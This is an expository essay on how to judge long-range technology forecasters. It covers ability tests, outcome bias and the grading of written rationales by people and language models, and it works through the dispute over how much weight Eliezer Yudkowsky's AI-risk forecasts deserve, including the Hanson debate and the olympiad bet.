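Unlike all of these methods, an ability test doesn't need a group of forecasters answering the same questions. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu call the lack of any record the "cold start" problem, and they compared tests with past performance over two seasons of a tournament, each lasting six to eight months. Intelligence consistently predicted accuracy. Tests taken beforehand usefully predicted who would do well when little past performance was available, but past performance became the stronger predictor as results accumulated. Earlier research had found that skill with numbers, a habit of checking first impressions, open-mindedness and knowledge of the subject all help.

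The institute has since built a one-hour test to identify reliable forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents it as an alternative to large tournaments, which take months to do this. An older approach, Cooke's method, asks experts factual questions from their own field and how sure they are of each answer. If an engineer is 90% sure of her answers but only half are right, this method can show that she is overconfident in an afternoon, whereas four long-range forecasts could not show it even after 25 years.

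Someone whose predictions all come due after 2050 will have no track record for decades, so an assessor learns more from testing that person than from testing a tournament veteran. But researchers can check a test only against resolved forecasts, nearly all of which had short horizons. A high score is therefore evidence of good long-range judgement only to the extent that short-range accuracy is. A very low score is easier to use, because someone who cannot assign sensible probabilities to events next month is unlikely to do better for 2055.

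## Can the reasoning be graded instead of the outcome?

Test scores and short-range records are evidence about the forecaster, but a funder has to act on a particular forecast, perhaps one about 2055. If the forecaster has written a rationale explaining the reasoning behind the number, an assessor can examine it immediately, whereas outcomes arrive late, are few, and depend partly on luck.

People who know an outcome also tend to misuse it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate the quality of thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chooses a heart operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05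 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Four students said afterwards that they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings showed that none of them had.

Those students saw both versions of each case, which may have suggested that the outcome mattered. In a later experiment with 111 students, each saw only one version. They imagined another student choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card drawn was red. One deck was half red and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the student wins with the unknown deck, switches to the half-red deck and wins again. Switching is a mistake here, because the first red card is evidence that the unknown deck has plenty of red. In another version, the student loses with the unknown deck, sensibly switches and loses again. After the two wins, 13 participants became more willing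 to let this student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less, so participants put more trust in the worse decision-maker.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that outcomes changed the ratings. This outcome bias is separate from hindsight bias, which can distort the grading of old predictions. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch found in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two biases independently affect how people judge a decision.

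These experiments don't justify ignoring outcomes. The students knew that the operation killed 8% of patients, whereas an assessor never knows the true chance of a technology arriving. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know everything the decision-maker knew. The error is giving it too much weight. Ada's three good outcomes gave her a Bayes factor of 3 over Ben, and an assessor who became certain of her judgement because of them would make the students' mistake.

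### What a grader can check

| Feature | What the grader asks | Technology example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class | How often have similar things happened, counting the failures? | Someone who expects sodium batteries to overtake lithium ones lists lithium's earlier rivals, including those that never reached the market. |
| Causal mechanism | What would bring the event about? | Someone who expects cheaper solar power points out that panel prices have fallen by about 20% each time total production doubled, and explains why production will double again. |
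| Steps with probabilities | What has to happen first, and how likely is each step if the earlier ones succeed? | Someone forecasting a crewed Mars landing gives separate chances for the rocket, the landing system and the funding. |
| Counter-arguments | Does the forecaster answer the best objection? | Someone who expects driverless lorries to replace most drivers deals with loading, breakdowns and legal liability. |
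| What would change the forecaster's mind | Which events would move the probability, and how far? | Someone who expects healthy people to buy brain implants by 2045 names the trial results that would halve the estimate. |

Suppose Erin and Finn both give a 30% chance that an airline will be carrying paying passengers on hydrogen-powered aircraft by the end of 2045. Finn writes that hydrogen holds almost three times as much energy per kilogram as jet fuel, that governments want clean flight, and that change is coming faster than the industry thinks.

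Erin starts with earlier attempts to change how aircraft are powered. Jets took 15 years to get from the first working engine in 1937 to the first airline service in 1952. But American engineers never flew an aircraft on nuclear power, and the Soviet Tu-155, which ran an engine on liquid hydrogen in 1988, never entered airline service. She then divides the question into steps. She gives a 75% chance that a manufacturer will have a certified aircraft in time, 60% that enough airports will then store the fuel, and 67% that an airline will then find the flights worth running:

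0.75 × 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.30

She thinks the best objection is that airlines could burn synthetic fuel in the aircraft they already own, so she keeps the last step at 67%. She gives even odds that a manufacturer will fly a full-size prototype by the end of 2035. If one does, she will raise her overall forecast to 50%, and if none does, she will lower it to 10%.

A grader can check nearly all of this. The average of 50% and 10% is 30%, so Erin's numbers are consistent. An airport engineer who thinks 60% is far too high can replace it with 30% and get 15% for the whole forecast. Finn's reasons would support 90% as easily as 30%. He also leaves out the main engineering difficulty, which is that liquid hydrogen takes up about four times as much space as jet fuel with the same energy.

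Erin and Finn will get identical scores on this question in 2045, whatever happens. They may still deserve different weight on the next question, like the two forecasters who both gave 18% to a North Korean bomb. If the aircraft is ready but the airports are not, an assessor will know which of Erin's estimates to distrust.

### Do better-argued forecasts turn out more accurate?

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, in which people wrote rationales for questions that later resolved. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to detect comparison classes (reference classes) and "dialectical complexity" (weighing conflicting views) in the rationales. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile in the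 summer of 2019, one forecaster wrote about how Kim Jong Un behaves when he feels ignored. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which is the kind of reasoning the software looks for.

| Correlation with a forecaster's accuracy | 2019 tournament (485 people) | Earlier tournament (1,948 yearly records) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing conflicting views | 0.20 | 0.28 |

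These correlations are real but modest, since even 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. Giving more reasons on one side of a question was less closely linked to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.11 in 2019. Some of the link between reasoning and accuracy may come from training and teamwork, which improved people's accuracy and changed how they wrote. In one season, forecasters ticked a box when they thought they had used a comparison class. Their ticks predicted accuracy less than half as well as the software did, so an assessor should read the rationale itself instead of relying on the forecaster's description of the method.

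In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score 55,463 rationales from the earlier tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. The model scored them for 60 patterns of reasoning, and the researchers combined the scores into one grade. The grade's correlation with accuracy was 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters with at least ten rationales. The correlation is lower for single forecasts partly because their results depend so much on luck. But someone with three long-range forecasts also offers only three samples of their reasoning, so an assessor cannot count on a correlation as high as 0.51.

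GPT-4o might have memorized the outcomes of events between 2011 and 2015, so the researchers also tested the method on forecasts made after its training data ended. The correlations persisted, at 0.16 and 0.46.

Rationales that matched their stated probabilities were associated with better accuracy, and Finn would fail that test. Oversimplification and extreme confidence were associated with worse accuracy. The grade was better at identifying weak forecasters than the best ones. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by grade, standardised accuracy rose by 0.24 from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest. Past accuracy was a better guide where it existed, as its correlation with the next season's accuracy was 0.70, against 0.55 for the grade.

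Of the five features in Erin's rationale, comparison classes and counter-arguments have the most support. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales, so its presence alone hardly distinguishes one forecaster from another. Fewer than 1% broke the question into parts to estimate separately, so the researchers dropped that pattern, and these data don't show whether it helps.

Human graders mostly did worse than the machine. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with forecast accuracy, against 0.23 for the machine's grades on the same rationales. The human ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the length of the rationale, which had almost nothing to do with accuracy. Humans were better at judging people across several rationales than at judging single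 forecasts, though they still trailed the machine (0.40 against 0.50). In the newer data, they matched the machine on single forecasts.

### Detailed knowledge or one big idea?

Few of these questions were about technology. In the 2019 tournament only 15 of 399 were, and one of those was about a deal between two Italian telecoms companies. Most of the evidence on technology forecasters comes from people who went back to old predictions and studied the reasons the forecasters gave.

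Luu graded the reasoning of the futurists whose predictions he had scored so low. He found that they applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew little about each subject, and seldom examined their past errors. The more accurate predictors he looked at, such as Yegge and Bill Gates's circle at Microsoft, knew their field in detail and learned from their mistakes. Luu wrote almost all of this before reading Tetlock's conclusions about what works, which he then found he largely agreed with.

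A grader could have marked down some of the weak arguments on the day they appeared, without waiting for an outcome. Kurzweil's 2001 forecast about life expectancy rested on his claim that it was already rising by almost half a year annually. Luu points out that the actual rise was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil also expected computer performance to grow ever faster, at a time when chip engineers widely expected that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains. The grader could have checked the first argument against a table of life expectancies and the second by asking someone in the chip industry.

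Luu admits that choosing the better predictors from memory may have biased his comparison. He also knew how their predictions had turned out, and a successful forecaster's knowledge tends to look deeper in hindsight.

Detailed knowledge can also mislead. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes a forecaster named Marc who finished in the top 2% of a tournament but did worse on China, the subject he knew best, until he worked to correct his biases. According to the article, many superforecasters with a specialism report the same problem, and confidence in one's own knowledge misleads more as the horizon grows. A grader should therefore look for both detailed knowledge and a reference class. An engineer's account of why hydrogen tanks will work deserves more credit if it also explains why earlier engineers with similar accounts were wrong.

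In 2014 Armstrong, with Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, examined five famous statements about AI, including Dreyfus's criticism of the field and Kurzweil's 1999 book. They classified each by the kind of claim it made and the method behind it, such as a causal model, a comparison with similar cases or an expert's unaided judgement. They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models did better than expert judgement. Five famous cases, analysed by people who knew the results, cannot prove this, but one of them shows how grading the reasoning could mislead. In the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI research, leading scientists listed definite problems and expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of them in a summer. A grader at the time would have struggled to find a better-qualified group or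 a clearer plan, but the problems took decades.

### Checking the working of AI forecasters

When people explain a forecast, they leave out much of what they read and considered. AI forecasting agents keep a record of every search and page, so a grader can compare their final reasons with the evidence. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions about events between October and December 2025. The agents could search only web pages that the researchers had saved when they wrote the questions.

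The researchers built a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.119, against 0.130 for the best ordinary agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A language model then ranked ten good forecasting habits by how prominent they were in each rationale. Asking in advance why the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three in 38% of the better forecaster's rationales and 10% of the Opus agent's. But the researchers had given only the better forecaster a set structure for its rationales, so some of that difference may come from the format.

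Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts, chosen because they had the worst scores or trailed the better forecaster by the most. They found a significant reasoning error in only 24, so judging the reasoning by the results would usually have been unfair.

One of the 24 concerned a Nigerian university lecturers' union that was already on a two-week warning strike. The agent gave a 72% chance that the union would call another nationwide strike, of at least a week, by the end of the year. It relied on the union president's threat that the next action would be total. At the same press conference, he had said that the union would meet first to decide. The agent recorded this during its research but left it out of its final reasoning, so someone who read only the final rationale could not have seen the omission. The better forecaster gave 30%, partly because the two sides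 had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, and no such strike took place.

### What happens when forecasters know that someone will grade their reasoning

The researchers who ran the 2011–2015 tournament tested this in its ten-month final season. They told three randomly assigned groups of forecasters that they would be judged only on accuracy (outcome accountability), only on the quality of their reasoning (process accountability), or equally on both. All three groups had the same training, including a checklist that begins with comparison classes. Half of the process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half came from other trained forecasters' ratings of the explanations.

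The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score for the averages, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. The outcome group scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group, whose members were accountable only for their reasoning, 0.33. The differences between individual forecasters were smaller. On questions from early in the season, individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate, and the outcome group pulled ahead later. Its members were learning their scores on about three questions a month. A forecaster whose predictions come due in 2050 gets no such feedback, so the early results are probably more relevant.

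The process group's explanations were more persuasive, leading readers to revise their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. When readers revised, they gained equally from either group's explanations. The process group also earned higher usefulness ratings, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for explanation length and checklist use. A funder who announced that grants would depend on well-argued forecasts might get longer rationales with more of the approved features, but no better forecasts. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that accountability generally did not improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made them worse. Long-range technology forecasting is highly random and often politically charged.

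### Where the grades go wrong

Graders tend to prefer arguments for what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies of whether it deters murder. Each side thought the study that supported its view was better. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2035 will probably favor a rationale that says so. Hiding the forecaster's probability helps little, because the argument usually reveals it. An assessor could instead recruit graders from both sides and count only the faults and merits that both sides report.

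Forecasters can also be right for bad reasons. Admirers of Buckminster Fuller say he predicted Bitcoin, because he expected an accounting system that measured wealth in energy and creating Bitcoin uses energy. In the interview, which Luu listened to, Fuller argued that energy can't be destroyed, so wealth can only increase, and that the new system would make the whole world successful. Given this reasoning, he deserves little of the credit. Reviewers can miss such cases because they usually start from failures. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that their review covered only poor results and would have missed forecasts that scored well despite bad reasoning.

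Forecasters with real knowledge can also write weak rationales. An engineer who has spent 20 years on fuel tanks may give a good probability but explain it in one dull sentence, while an outsider who writes well may produce three pages. An assessor can reduce this problem by questioning the engineer before grading the answer.

The largest gap between these studies and long-range predictions is the time horizon. Questions in the 2019 tournament stayed open for 97 days on average, and those in Bench to the Future 2 resolved in under three months. Over 30 years, some signs of good reasoning may no longer hold, or may even reverse. In the 2026 study by Karvetski and colleagues, calling an outcome inevitable or impossible counted in a forecast's favour. That makes sense over a few months, when usually nothing happens, but someone who calls a technology impossible by 2055 has far less evidence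 for the claim.

Nobody has yet collected a large set of long-range rationales and waited for the outcomes. The 2022 tournament on risks to humanity may provide a first test, because its participants argued in writing about questions that resolve in 2030. Researchers could grade those arguments now and check in 2030 whether the grades predicted the accuracy of the eight-year forecasts.

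## How far should old mistakes count against a forecaster? The dispute over Eliezer Yudkowsky

Readers who cannot settle an argument about future technology often ask how well the person making it has predicted things before. One hard case is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did more than anyone else to develop and spread the idea that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He now thinks it almost certainly will, as he said in an April 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, worried that newcomers were adopting this conclusion out of respect for Yudkowsky. His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) argues that Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve no more weight than those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject.

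The weight given to Yudkowsky's estimate can matter a great deal. If a reader averages his estimate, taken as 95%, with those of twelve people who all say 10%, the result is about 17% with equal weights. If Yudkowsky gets half the total weight, it is about 53%.

### Two predictions that failed

Garfinkel's oldest example concerns molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. Yudkowsky wrote an essay on it as a teenager and last revised it in 1999, at about 20. He guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010", slightly earlier than the date of about 2013 he attributed to Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea. He considered deliberate misuse a virtual certainty and wanted humanity to build superintelligent AI before then. Garfinkel understands this to be a large part of why the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research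 Institute (MIRI) was founded.

Garfinkel calls this a prediction of near-term extinction, but Yudkowsky's date was for the technology, and he got that date wrong. His claim about misuse is untested because nobody has built the machines. Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, commented below the essay that Yudkowsky may have meant only that some misuse was certain, not that it would kill everyone.

Another commenter doubted that humanity's survival should count against such forecasts, since nobody would be alive to notice a correct one. Someone replied with a story about two prisoners, one of whom says that a device in their room is a bomb with a 50% chance of exploding each minute. If he is right, their chance of surviving ten minutes is about 1 in 1,000, so if they are still alive after 12 hours, they should stop believing the claim. The commenter conceded the point. Still, someone who forecasts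 extinction can only lose credit on whether it happens, and has to gain credit from predictions about earlier events.

The second failure was a 2001 prediction about AI. Yudkowsky expected his small institute to develop an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". It did not. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in a comment on Garfinkel's essay that the original text called the dates only a guess, and he read them as a 70% range, not a 90% one. If Yudkowsky split the remaining probability equally between earlier and later dates, a 70% range left a 15% chance that no such AI would arrive by 2020, and a 90% range left 5%. Someone who had been 99% sure of that outcome gave it about 7 times as much probability as Yudkowsky did in the first case and 20 times as much in the second.

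One defender counts another of Yudkowsky's early dates as a success, his 1999 estimate that 2020 was the most realistic date for AI to surpass humans. The defender expects this to happen in the 2020s and points out that almost everyone else in 1999 would have put the chance of that near zero. If it does happen, Yudkowsky will deserve credit against those people, as Simon and Newell did against the sceptics about computer chess. He would deserve it only for the date, and his forecast about his own team would still be wrong.

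### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Garfinkel describes his remaining examples as disputable. The main one is Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky argued that AI would "go FOOM", meaning that one system would improve itself until it was far more intelligent than anything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him defining "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He pictured a small programming team with a few deep insights and little computing power. Hanson expected more gradual progress across many groups, driven by computing power and accumulated knowledge.

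| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI need huge amounts of computing power and data? | No, mainly insight | Yes | Hanson |
| Who makes the progress? | One small team | Many competing groups | Hanson |
| What does the software look like? | A simple general design | Many specialised parts, with knowledge that people have entered by hand | Yudkowsky |
| How suddenly does AI overtake people? | In weeks or hours | Gradually | Not settled |

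People who know the debate well still disagree about who did better. Christiano said that the world looked more like Hanson's predictions on how gradual and widely spread progress would be, but that Hanson's dates for AI looked bad. Gwern Branwen was amazed that anyone could think the last decade had vindicated Hanson, because a few dozen lines of general-purpose code now solve problems in many fields. Garfinkel accepts that Hanson was wrong to praise Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Bensinger defends Yudkowsky but accepts that Yudkowsky underestimated how much computing power AI would need. The verdict depends on which row of the table matters most. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky attached probabilities to these claims in 2008, so an assessor cannot calculate a score for either of them.

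Even the largest question, whether AI will lead to doom, may never have a clear answer. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson's current estimate of the chance of doom below 1% and Yudkowsky's above 99%, but adds that Yudkowsky would count even Hanson's optimistic future as doom.

Garfinkel's other disputable examples are about arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments of the time had too many gaps to justify that. He also thinks Yudkowsky relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. After the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained that Yudkowsky may have meant something more defensible, Garfinkel said he might drop that example.

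These examples can persuade only readers who already share Garfinkel's view of the arguments. Habryka finds the same arguments sound and puts the chance of AI doom above 50%, so he would count them in Yudkowsky's favour. Readers who do share Garfinkel's view risk counting it twice. They will already have a low estimate of the danger because they find the arguments weak, and if they then give Yudkowsky less weight for having believed them, they may lower that estimate again for the same reason.

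### A list chosen for its failures

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a full review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He still thought the selection was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes, and newcomers seldom heard about the failures. Habryka replied that he could write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, the movement most of the essay's readers belonged to.

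If Habryka is right, the list is weak evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a critic could compile such a list for 90% of overconfident forecasters and 60% of careful ones. Finding one would then favour overconfidence by only 1.5 to 1. If a critic could do it for only 10% of careful forecasters, the ratio would be 9 to 1.

Garfinkel thinks very few people of about 20 conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to prevent it. Bensinger agrees that this is unusual but thinks better of Yudkowsky for acting on his beliefs than of people who hold strange opinions and do nothing about them. That may be a reason to admire Yudkowsky, but it also suggests that he was very confident about a technology that did not arrive.

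Garfinkel later conceded that he had not defended his main claim well enough. He had shown some bad predictions but had not weighed them against Yudkowsky's early warnings and long study of the subject. He said he should either have argued for the comparison or presented the essay as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He still thinks the record shows a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

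### Should predictions made at twenty still count?

Habryka compared the nanotechnology example to digging up someone's old school essays. He offered some of his own teenage beliefs, including that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. Yudkowsky has disowned what he wrote before about 2002 and has published a long series of essays on his early mistakes. Garfinkel replied that those essays mostly explain why Yudkowsky was slow to see the danger of AI, and that he could not find one about what Yudkowsky had learned from getting dates wrong.

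Disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from the record, as another commenter pointed out, but it can change how much weight the prediction should get in judging later ones. Old errors should count less against a forecaster who now uses a different method than against one who only regrets the result. Habryka found a later passage that he reads as an admission of this kind, in which Yudkowsky blames his early mistakes partly on not knowing about cognitive biases or probability distributions.

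Ignoring old predictions altogether would be a mistake, because a long-range forecast is always old by the time it resolves, and the forecaster often made it early in their career. If assessors threw out every prediction more than 20 years old, nobody would ever have a record on forecasts longer than 20 years. Garfinkel makes a related point, that old examples are usually the clearest.

An assessor can discount an old result without ignoring it by shrinking its Bayes factor. Giving a result half weight means taking the square root of that factor, so the 6.6 to 1 against Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast becomes about 2.6 to 1. The same discount has to apply to his early successes. His admirers give him great credit for worrying about AI years before most experts did, but much of that work is also about 20 years old. Some of the credit belongs to others. In a 1998 exchange, Yudkowsky suggested letting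 a superintelligent AI choose its own morality, and Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motive to act morally.

### Do errors about nanotechnology carry over to AI?

Garfinkel thinks the nanotechnology error is relevant because Yudkowsky was far more certain than most informed people that nanotechnology would soon destroy the world, just as he now is about AI. Bensinger accepts the error as evidence that Yudkowsky tends to expect technologies sooner than they arrive, but thinks his later AI forecasts don't fit that pattern. Bensinger suspects that around 2010 to 2014 Yudkowsky expected AI to take longer than most people who worried about it did. Yudkowsky also expected computers to take longer to master Go than his fellow researcher Carl Shulman did.

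Yudkowsky has been overconfident on more than one subject. He wrongly predicted that physicists would prove mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. Commenters also cited his insistence that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is obviously correct. Christiano, who thinks the interpretation is likely, found Yudkowsky too confident about it but said this was not part of a track record, because nothing had happened since to settle the question.

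An error about when nanotechnology will arrive is little evidence about how AI systems will behave, since the two questions depend on different facts. A habit of overconfidence is more likely to carry over, because it affects how a person turns any facts into a probability. An assessor who accepts the old mistakes as evidence of this habit should move Yudkowsky's extreme probabilities towards the middle without assuming that his reasons are wrong.

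### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the most prominent reply to Garfinkel. He thought many people were giving Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he rejected the claim that they deserved no more weight than other people's. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He argued that people with cleaner records had mostly made no large claims, often because they had not had the early insights. He thought the effective altruism community's strong shift in Yudkowsky's direction over the previous decade was stronger evidence than anything in Garfinkel's essay.

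Garfinkel answered that being an unusually inventive thinker and having unusually trustworthy probabilities are different things. The first person to take a theory seriously may have had better insight, but may also have been too quick to believe. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine would have moved other people's estimates up, but that would not show that 50% had been reasonable. (The five years ended without such a war.)

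By Bensinger's own account, Yudkowsky loses credit relative to Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, for not foreseeing the success of deep learning. Legg and Amodei also made bold claims early, so originality alone doesn't explain Yudkowsky's misses.

Ngo and Garfinkel agree that Yudkowsky is overconfident. Ngo would correct for the overconfidence and then give his outlook substantial weight, because readers mainly need help deciding which ideas to take seriously. Shah objected that people who hand out money need the probabilities. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction helps in only 1 future in 10,000. At 95%, which another commenter guessed was nearer Yudkowsky's real estimate, it helps in 1 in 20, which is 500 times as many.

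Ngo replied that funders should divide their resources among a few coherent outlooks instead of adopting anyone's answers one question at a time. A large error in one probability would then matter less. Shah agreed that this was reasonable but pointed out that the weights still matter, since raising Yudkowsky's share from 10% to 20% doubles the resources that go to his priorities. Ngo's method is therefore safer for a reader choosing what to study than for a funder.

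Ngo also warned that some people report probabilities based on their own view of the evidence, while others average in what their colleagues think. Those who average will usually look better calibrated, even if they have added nothing new. An assessor should ask which kind of probability a forecaster is giving before comparing scores.

### The olympiad forecasts

One comparison avoids most of these problems, because both forecasters wrote down probabilities for the same event in advance. In November 2021 Yudkowsky put at least a 16% chance on an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by the end of 2025, and said he would have to look into it before going higher. Christiano gave 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, then wrote "Maybe I'll go 8%" for a gold medal. He recorded his own probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16% in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*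 in February 2022. When Yudkowsky did not revise his figure, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

Yudkowsky had written of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had written of an AI built before the olympiad in July. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a newer model could qualify by solving the 2024 paper. Christiano said he would judge on the 2025 contest only. The gold-standard results that July satisfied both versions, so the difference did not matter. OpenAI's statement, which Willison (2025) quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, describes two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet access, as for human contestants.

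The gold medal favoured Yudkowsky by a Bayes factor of 2, the figure Christiano had promised in advance. An observer who had trusted the two men equally would now put 67% on Yudkowsky, while one who had favoured Christiano by 4 to 1 would still favour him by 2 to 1. With the factor of 1.05 that a commenter preferred, the first observer would put only 51% on Yudkowsky.

The result also doesn't show that Yudkowsky forecasts better than other informed people, which was Garfinkel's original question. He had given a gold only a 16% chance. A commenter on Christiano's post publicly said 30%, which beats Yudkowsky's forecast by almost as much as his beat Christiano's. Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would have given more than 16%, though he guessed that most academics in AI would have agreed with him.

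Luck in which problems were set weakens the evidence further. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the AI systems solved, just enough for gold, were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was far beyond anything it had managed. Christiano had expected this kind of luck to matter, because some years' exams contain several easy problems and the bet covered four olympiads. He was more confident that AI would not solve the hardest problem, and neither system did in 2025, but Yudkowsky had given no probability for that.

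The bet was also a weak test of the two men's main disagreement, over whether AI will advance smoothly or in a sudden jump. Christiano called it mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. But he wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Those changes multiply the odds by about 2.3 and 2, so by his own estimates the gold was at least as informative about AI as about Yudkowsky. An observer who agreed would move towards Yudkowsky's view of AI because of how the AI systems performed, but would have little new reason to adopt his probability of extinction.

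## Why do forecasters stay vague, and what would make them precise?

Christiano and Yudkowsky could compare their olympiad forecasts because both had written down a number and a date. Most people who talk about future technology give neither. Suppose Hana, who writes popular books about energy, says in 2026 that fusion "could be powering homes in the coming decades". There will never be a date when someone can show that she was wrong. Her colleague Ivan gives a 35% chance that a fusion station will be selling electricity by the end of 2050, so anyone can score his forecast when that date arrives.

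Readers tend to fill in Hana's missing probability after they know the result. If a station opens, "could" looks like a prediction, perhaps 60%. If none does, it looks like a remark about a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, which leaves 90% for what happened. Hana therefore gets credit for 60% on one outcome and 90% on the other, although the two should add up to 100%. Against Ivan's 35%, this gives her a Bayes factor of 60/35, or 1.7, if a station opens and 90/65, or 1.4, if none does, so she beats him either way even though she never gave a probability.

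Ivan can also lose credit when he has done nothing wrong. In their 2015 book Superforecasting, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe how people read any forecast above 50% as "yes" and any below it as "no". When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, on average three in ten won't happen, and many readers will count each of those as a mistake.

Vagueness doesn't always protect the speaker. In 2007 Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said there was "no chance" of the iPhone getting "any significant market share", and people still list this among the worst technology predictions. Tetlock and Gardner point out that he didn't say what counted as significant, in which market or by when. By 2013 the iPhone had about 40% of the American smartphone market but only about 6% of worldwide sales of all mobile phones. Ballmer had guessed 2 or 3% in the same interview,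 so he was wrong by much less than the famous quotation suggests. Because he left the terms open, his critics could choose the harshest reading.

Vague words can also hide disagreement among the people who use them. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Their colleague Sherman Kent then asked what odds each had meant, and the answers ran from 20% to 80%. Dhami and Mandel report in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that people prefer to express uncertainty in words, and that words let them save face.

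### How audiences react to a surprise

A forecaster who fears embarrassment might still do better with numbers, at least for unlikely events. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark told 291 people about a volcanologist who forecast whether lava would travel 3.5 km. The forecast called this "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both expressions, in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

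The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, but lost most after saying "unlikely" and least after saying "20%". Adding the number in brackets after the word helped little, and "unlikely (20% likelihood)" still did significantly worse than the number alone. In two further experiments, about floods and forest fires, ranges such as "10–30%" held up as well as "20%". Forecasters can therefore admit that they are unsure of the exact probability without losing more credibility than they would with a single number. The wording made no clear difference to what people said they would do, such as evacuating a city, so the evidence is about ratings, not behaviour.

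Jenkins and colleagues think the explanation is a phrase's direction, meaning which outcome it draws attention to. "Unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "20%" leaves room for both outcomes. Jenkins (2018) set out to test whether audiences judge a forecaster by how well the phrase's direction matches the outcome. If they do, "unlikely" should earn more credit than "20%" whenever the event doesn't happen, which is four times in five. Experiments with a fictional stock adviser have found this. A forecaster should therefore look better most of the time by saying "unlikely", but lose less credibility with "20%" when the event does happen.

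A forecaster who says 70% gets no such protection from using a number. Jenkins and colleagues found no difference between words and numbers when a "likely" event failed to happen. They also expect a phrase such as "a chance", which suggests that an event could happen without implying that it will, to do better after a surprise than "unlikely". Hana's "could" is such a phrase.

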